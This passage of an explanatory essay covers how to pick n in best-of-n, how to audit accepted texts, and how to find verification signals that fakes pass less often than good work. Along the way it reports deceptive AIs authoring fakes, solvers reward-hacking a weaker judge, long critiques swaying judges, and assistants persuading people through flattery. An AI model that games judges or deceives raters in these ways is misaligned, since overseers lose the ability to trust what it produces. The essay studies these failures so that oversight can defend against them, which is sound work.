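The user estimates the average quality of best-of-n by multiplying each text's true quality by its weight and adding up the results. They repeat this for several values of n and choose the one with the highest estimate. They don't have to generate n samples repeatedly, and the experts read each text only once.

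Suppose experts study 200 texts in detail and find that the two with the highest scores are fakes, the next 18 are good, and the other 180 are not. The estimated chance that best-of-n returns a good text is 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. That is 36 percent for n = 5, 71 percent for n = 25, 37 percent for n = 100 and 13 percent for n = 200, so the best choice of n is about 25.

With only two fakes in the sample, their true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent, but the best n doesn't depend on it very strongly. If fakes made up the top 3 percent, the best n would be 17, with 43 percent good results, and n = 25 would still give 40 percent. If they made up the top 0.3 percent, the best n would be about 35, with 88 percent good results, compared with 86 percent at n = 25. The sample is therefore much more useful for choosing n than for predicting how good the results will be.

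The estimate is useless for an n much larger than the sample. At n = 200, the highest-scoring text gets 63 percent of the weight, so one expert's opinion of it would determine most of the estimate. A user who wants 20 texts in the top 1/n needs a sample of about 20n, or 500 texts for n = 25. To reduce the experts' reading, the user can score a large pool automatically, have the experts read a few dozen texts from each of the top tenth, the top hundredth and the top thousandth, and then weight each group by its share of the pool.

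The trusted judgments also have to be more accurate than the score. If the careful readers accept the same fakes as the ordinary raters, the estimated curve keeps rising and the user picks too large an n. The HedgeTune paper suggests using a stronger but more expensive model as the trusted judge. Such a model catches a small reward model's errors but may make the same errors as human experts.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm, so developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on principle. This is too pessimistic for best-of-n on a fixed base model within the range the trusted sample covers, because every text the procedure could return comes from a distribution the user has already sampled. The argument is more convincing beyond that range. *Embedded Agency* suggests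 that the types of Goodhart failure tend to appear one after another as optimization gets stronger, with adversarial failures last. A sample that contains no deliberate deception at n = 25 can't show whether any would appear at n = 100,000, so the size of the trusted sample is a sensible upper limit on n even if the estimated curve is still rising there.

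## Choosing a signal that is harder to fake and auditing the results

When fakes far outnumber good texts, no cutoff on the same rating gives mostly good work. The user needs a different signal, one that passes far fewer of the fakes. Take the earlier request for a solution to a famous open problem, with 1,000 persuasive fakes for every good text, and suppose that the signal passes 90 percent of good texts. By the odds formula, the result then depends on how many fakes pass:

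| Fakes that pass | Good share of accepted texts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The signal has to be 9,000 times as likely to pass a good text as a fake for 90 percent of accepted texts to be good. Ordinary approval is far less selective. GPT-5.2 Pro, judging university-level proofs, was only about 2.4 times as likely to pass a sound proof as a flawed one. Requiring approval from eleven such judges would be enough if their mistakes were fully independent, but it would also reject about two thirds of the sound proofs.

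### Proofs that a computer checks

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is computed like the determinant, except that all the products are added instead of half being subtracted. The conjecture is that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs have Lean versions, which certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

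Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement means VP ≠ VNP. If the formal definition of a circuit left out multiplication, for example, no circuit could compute the permanent of even a two-by-two matrix. The formal statement would then be easy to prove, but the proof would not show that VP ≠ VNP.

Mistakes that make a statement too strong tend to come to light, because the statement is then usually false and has no proof. For example, a formal statement of the theorem could never pass if it included number systems where addition and subtraction are the same operation, because the permanent equals the determinant there. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are the dangerous ones. One way to find them is to use the same definitions to prove something familiar, such as that small circuits can compute the determinant. This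 proof would fail at once if the definition of a circuit left out multiplication.

Checking the statement of a theorem takes far less reading than checking its proof, because a user only has to understand the statement and the definitions it depends on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which is still more than most people would want to read.

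Aaronson expects some people to reject the VP ≠ VNP proofs because the Lean code "deviates slightly from the natural-language version", and has little patience with them. A deviation matters only if the formal theorem no longer implies the result the user wants. The two papers themselves prove different lower bounds on circuit size. Anthropic's grows roughly like e^((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's like e^((log n)^(5/4)). Either bound settles the conjecture because both eventually exceed every polynomial, but a formal bound of n¹⁰ would not settle it because n¹⁰ is itself a polynomial.

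The user should settle the formal statement before asking for proofs. Suppose a model writes both the statement and the proof. Once in 1,000 attempts it writes a wrong statement that is trivial to prove, and once in a million it proves a correct one. About 1,000 proofs of wrong statements will pass for each proof of the right one. Hubinger and colleagues warned that any verification mechanism is likely to have vulnerabilities, especially if people read the output. Lean checks only the formal part, so the prose around a valid proof can still mislead readers about what the proof means.

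### New data and later outcomes

Most research has no proof checker, and expert review is a poor substitute. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analyzed data on four research questions and reached opposite conclusions. Human and AI reviewers found no major methodological errors in most of the analyses, whichever side they supported. Agreement between human reviewers was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If only one of the two conclusions is right, passing such a review hardly changes the odds that an analysis reached the right conclusion.

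Running the same analysis on the same data would give the same conclusion, so a useful replication needs new data. Suppose a replication confirms a real effect 90 percent of the time and a false one 2.5 percent of the time. If there are 1,000 false results for every real one, 56 percent of the results that pass two replications are real, and 98 percent of those that pass three are. However, 27 percent of real effects fail at least one of the three.

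This calculation requires the replications to fail independently. If every laboratory uses the same faulty instrument, a false result can pass any number of replications. Replication can also confirm a real effect without exposing a wrong explanation for it. Later outcomes have similar limits. We can soon check a forecast about next month, but we may learn too late whether a plan for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet works.

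Raters can also learn whom to trust by seeing outcomes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the reliable one. Flattery was the tactic that most often accompanied successful persuasion. Five short conversations provide little experience, but raters who never find out whether they were right may not do much better with more.

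### Helping raters find faults

An assistant improves the odds that approved work is good only if it lowers the approval rate of fakes by a larger factor than the approval rate of good work. Overall accuracy may not show whether it does. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on questions about facts, reasoning, deception and unsafe plans. It combined the answers of three people by vote. One kind of assistant offered three possible answers with reasons. Another split the question into parts and filled in most of them.

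With the second assistant, raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 percent, but their accuracy on questions the underlying model had answered wrongly fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. With the first assistant, accuracy on such questions fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Raters also missed more of the detailed unsafe plans. They overlooked 10.3 percent without help, 18.8 percent with one assistant and 15.1 percent with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.

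The kind of help raters get from an AI affects how accurate they are. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI checker correctly judged 87.7 percent of the full set, but it was less accurate than people on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those sentences, showing raters only the checker's search results and selected quotations raised their average accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. Their accuracy rose where the checker was right and did not fall where it was wrong. When raters also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but significantly worse where it was wrong.

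Jain and colleagues then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and left the rest to a majority vote of people who saw the evidence. Accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when people voted without help. Practice may explain part of that gain, because the assisted votes came from a later round that earlier participants could join. In a still later round, unassisted raters had improved enough that the evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy.

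*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a clearer success. Reviewers checked whether court cases met a list of requirements, with help from an assistant that cited relevant material. For one major class of errors, correct rejections of invalid cases and correct acceptances of valid ones each rose by nine percentage points, and review took less time. Reviewers can check requirements of this kind by looking up the relevant material, but a research plan can cite every source accurately and still fail because its central idea is wrong.

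People who question an assistant may end up less accurate than the assistant. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After talking to a language model, participants were right 71 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand made participants more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people searched the internet to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

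In a debate, an opponent argues the other side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate an unfamiliar technology, one defending a true statement about it and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Reading the debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single advocate did not help. When groups voted, with more weight for confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion within the group did not improve accuracy further.

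These gains are real but small compared with what a hard request requires. If judges are equally likely to err in either direction, a verdict that is right 57.6 percent of the time multiplies the odds by about 1.4, and the weighted vote multiplies them by about 1.9. The fakes that still pass are those whose fault the critic can't find or can't explain to the judge.

Critics can exploit judges too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers. When they trained the same model to criticize solutions as well, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent instead of 72.6. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew long and the judge sided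 with them almost every time, even against good solutions. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left less room for subtle objections.

### Raters with different blind spots

Two raters who each pass one fake in 100 would together pass one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. If each passes a share p of fakes and their mistakes have a correlation of φ, the share that both pass is

p² + φp(1 − p).

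Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini. These figures cover all kinds of mistakes on their questions, so they are only a rough guide to how often two raters would pass the same fake. With p at 1 percent, a person and a model would both pass about 42 fakes in 10,000, and the two models would both pass about 60. If 90 percent of good texts pass both raters, the good share in the opening example is 18 percent with a person and a model and 13 percent with the two models, compared with 90 percent if the raters' errors were independent.

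Mixing people and models is therefore better than adding another model, but users still have to measure how often both approve the same fakes. Requiring approval from both also avoids having to decide whether to believe the person or the model on each question. Shi and colleagues tried to make that decision using confidence. Choosing perfectly would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 percent with Sonnet, but even their best rules did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone.

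The raters should also vote before they talk. In the AI panels of Carro and colleagues, judges tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges primed with correct beliefs abandoned the right answer 16.5 percent of the time, while those primed with false beliefs adopted it only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, respectively. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

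### Asking for an origin instead of praise

The user can also improve the prior odds without changing the raters. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on the text being written by identifiable people and coming from a time or source that makes a deceptive AI an unlikely author. Instead of "a proof that experts admired", the user might request a paper by a particular research group, with a date and web address from before capable AI existed.

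Conditioning on human authorship removes only some of the fakes. Suppose there are 1,000 fakes for each good text, of which 900 are honest mistakes and 100 are the work of deceptive AIs. Even a perfect condition would leave the 900 honest mistakes. Naming an unusually careful author would reduce those too, but if the request is for a solution to a famous open problem, the most likely paper by that author is a partial result.

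The label can also be false, because a model can condition only on an observed date or address, and somebody may have faked or mislabelled either. Supporting detail helps here too. Hubinger and colleagues also consider removing all AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict any, but finding all of it now looks very difficult. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors missed more than 96 percent of AI-rewritten abstracts that had been further altered to look human. The detectors flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but they flagged many that an AI had only lightly edited. A reliable date is therefore better evidence of human authorship than a detector's verdict. Even removing all AI-written text would leave text that an AI had persuaded a person to write.

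Predicting the past has its own drawbacks. If developers train a model only on old data, it has less to learn from. They can instead train it on all available data and ask about an alternative past, but the model may treat the request as fiction or as a sign of manipulation because its training data contradict that past.

Another approach is to split a problem into parts and request a short piece of human work on each. If each request has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of returning a deceptive AI's work, 1,000 requests have a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once. Comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer reduces this danger, provided that a single bad output can't do harm. Hubinger and colleagues advise against feeding each result into the next request, because people are very unlikely to produce a year of research overnight, which makes an AI author more likely.

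The greatest drawback of conditioning on human authorship is that it cannot safely draw out work beyond what some human society could produce. This limit matters more now that AI systems have proved VP ≠ VNP, because an accurate model asked for a human paper from 2015 should predict one without such a proof. Hubinger and colleagues suggest testing increasingly improbable conditions and stopping when the model's performance no longer improves, since going further adds risk without producing better work.

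### Reading what the model represents as true

A model that writes a convincing false proof may represent internally that a step fails. If so, reading that representation would give a signal that doesn't depend on how the text looks. Shi and colleagues tried a simple version with Qwen 3.5 9B, a model whose internals are open. They collected its answers to questions with known solutions and recorded the list of numbers h that the network computes halfway through its layers at the end of each answer. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from h whether the answer is correct. A typical linear probe calculates

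P(correct) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(w · h + b))],

where training sets the weights w and the constant b.

The obvious alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. In the same study, a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 73 percent of the time for Sonnet and 68 percent for Gemini, where chance is 50 percent. A probe would have to do far better to pass only one fake in 10,000.

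The labels pose a deeper problem. If experts label the training examples, a probe could track either whether an answer is true or whether experts would accept it. These differ only on answers that the experts misjudge, and there the labels match what experts accept, not what is true. A probe also can't catch a mistake that the model doesn't recognize. For now, a probe is more useful for choosing which texts to examine closely than for deciding which to accept.

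### Auditing the accepted texts

Any signal's approval rate for fakes is an estimate from earlier tests, which may have left out a kind of fake that appears among the accepted texts. An audit measures the result directly by checking a random sample of accepted texts with a slow, expensive method that played no part in the selection. For example, specialists might spend weeks reconstructing an argument, or a laboratory might repeat an experiment. The auditors shouldn't know the ratings, and mixing in some rejected texts keeps them from assuming that everything they read has already passed.

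The texts to audit have to be chosen at random. Checking the most suspicious ones helps find fakes but gives a poor estimate of how many there are, and checking the shortest or clearest ones will probably make the estimate too low.

If a share p of the accepted texts are fakes, the chance of finding none in 60 checks is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives p = 4.9 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit when no fakes are found. If one of the 60 is a fake, the limit rises to about 8 percent. At the same confidence level, a claim that fewer than 10 percent are fakes requires at least 29 checks without a fake.

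These limits assume that the auditors recognize every fake. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44 percent of the errors planted in an AI judge's output and objected to 10 percent of its correct output. If auditors catch 44 percent of fakes, finding none in 60 checks puts the upper limit at about 11 percent, not 5. Auditors could also raise false alarms, so each item they flag would need a second check before it was counted as a fake.

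Very hard requests may yield too few accepted texts for an audit. With 1,000 fakes per good text and a signal that passes one fake in 10,000, only about one convincing text in 1,000 passes. Collecting 60 accepted texts would take about 60,000 convincing candidates. A user with three accepted texts should check all three as thoroughly as possible. Auditing easier requests would give a larger sample, but the result might not apply to the harder ones, since fakes are usually more common among answers to harder requests.

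### When an audit finds fakes

Suppose the user has accepted 1,000 texts and finds three fakes in a random 60. Throwing out those three hardly helps, because an estimated 47 more remain among the 940 unchecked texts. The user should stop relying on the whole batch and work out why the raters passed the three. If they share a fault, such as an unstated assumption, someone can search the other texts for it. The user should then change the signal so that it catches this fault, filter the original model's outputs again, and audit a fresh random sample.

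Adding the audit itself to the filter can improve the accepted texts considerably. If half of them are fakes and the audit method catches 95 percent of fakes without rejecting good work, using it on every text lowers the share of fakes from 50 to about 5 percent. But the same method can then no longer measure how many fakes remain. Every remaining text has already passed it, so repeating it would find nothing, whether the remaining share was 5 percent or 50. A new audit therefore needs a different method.

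The same thing happens more slowly if the user keeps changing prompts or raters until an audit finds no fakes. Suppose 5 percent of accepted texts are fakes under every version the user tries. An audit of 60 texts has a 4.6 percent chance of finding no fakes, so after 20 versions there is a 61 percent chance that at least one audit has found none by luck. To avoid this, the user can reserve one expensive check, settle every other choice, and then apply the check once to a fresh sample from the final version.
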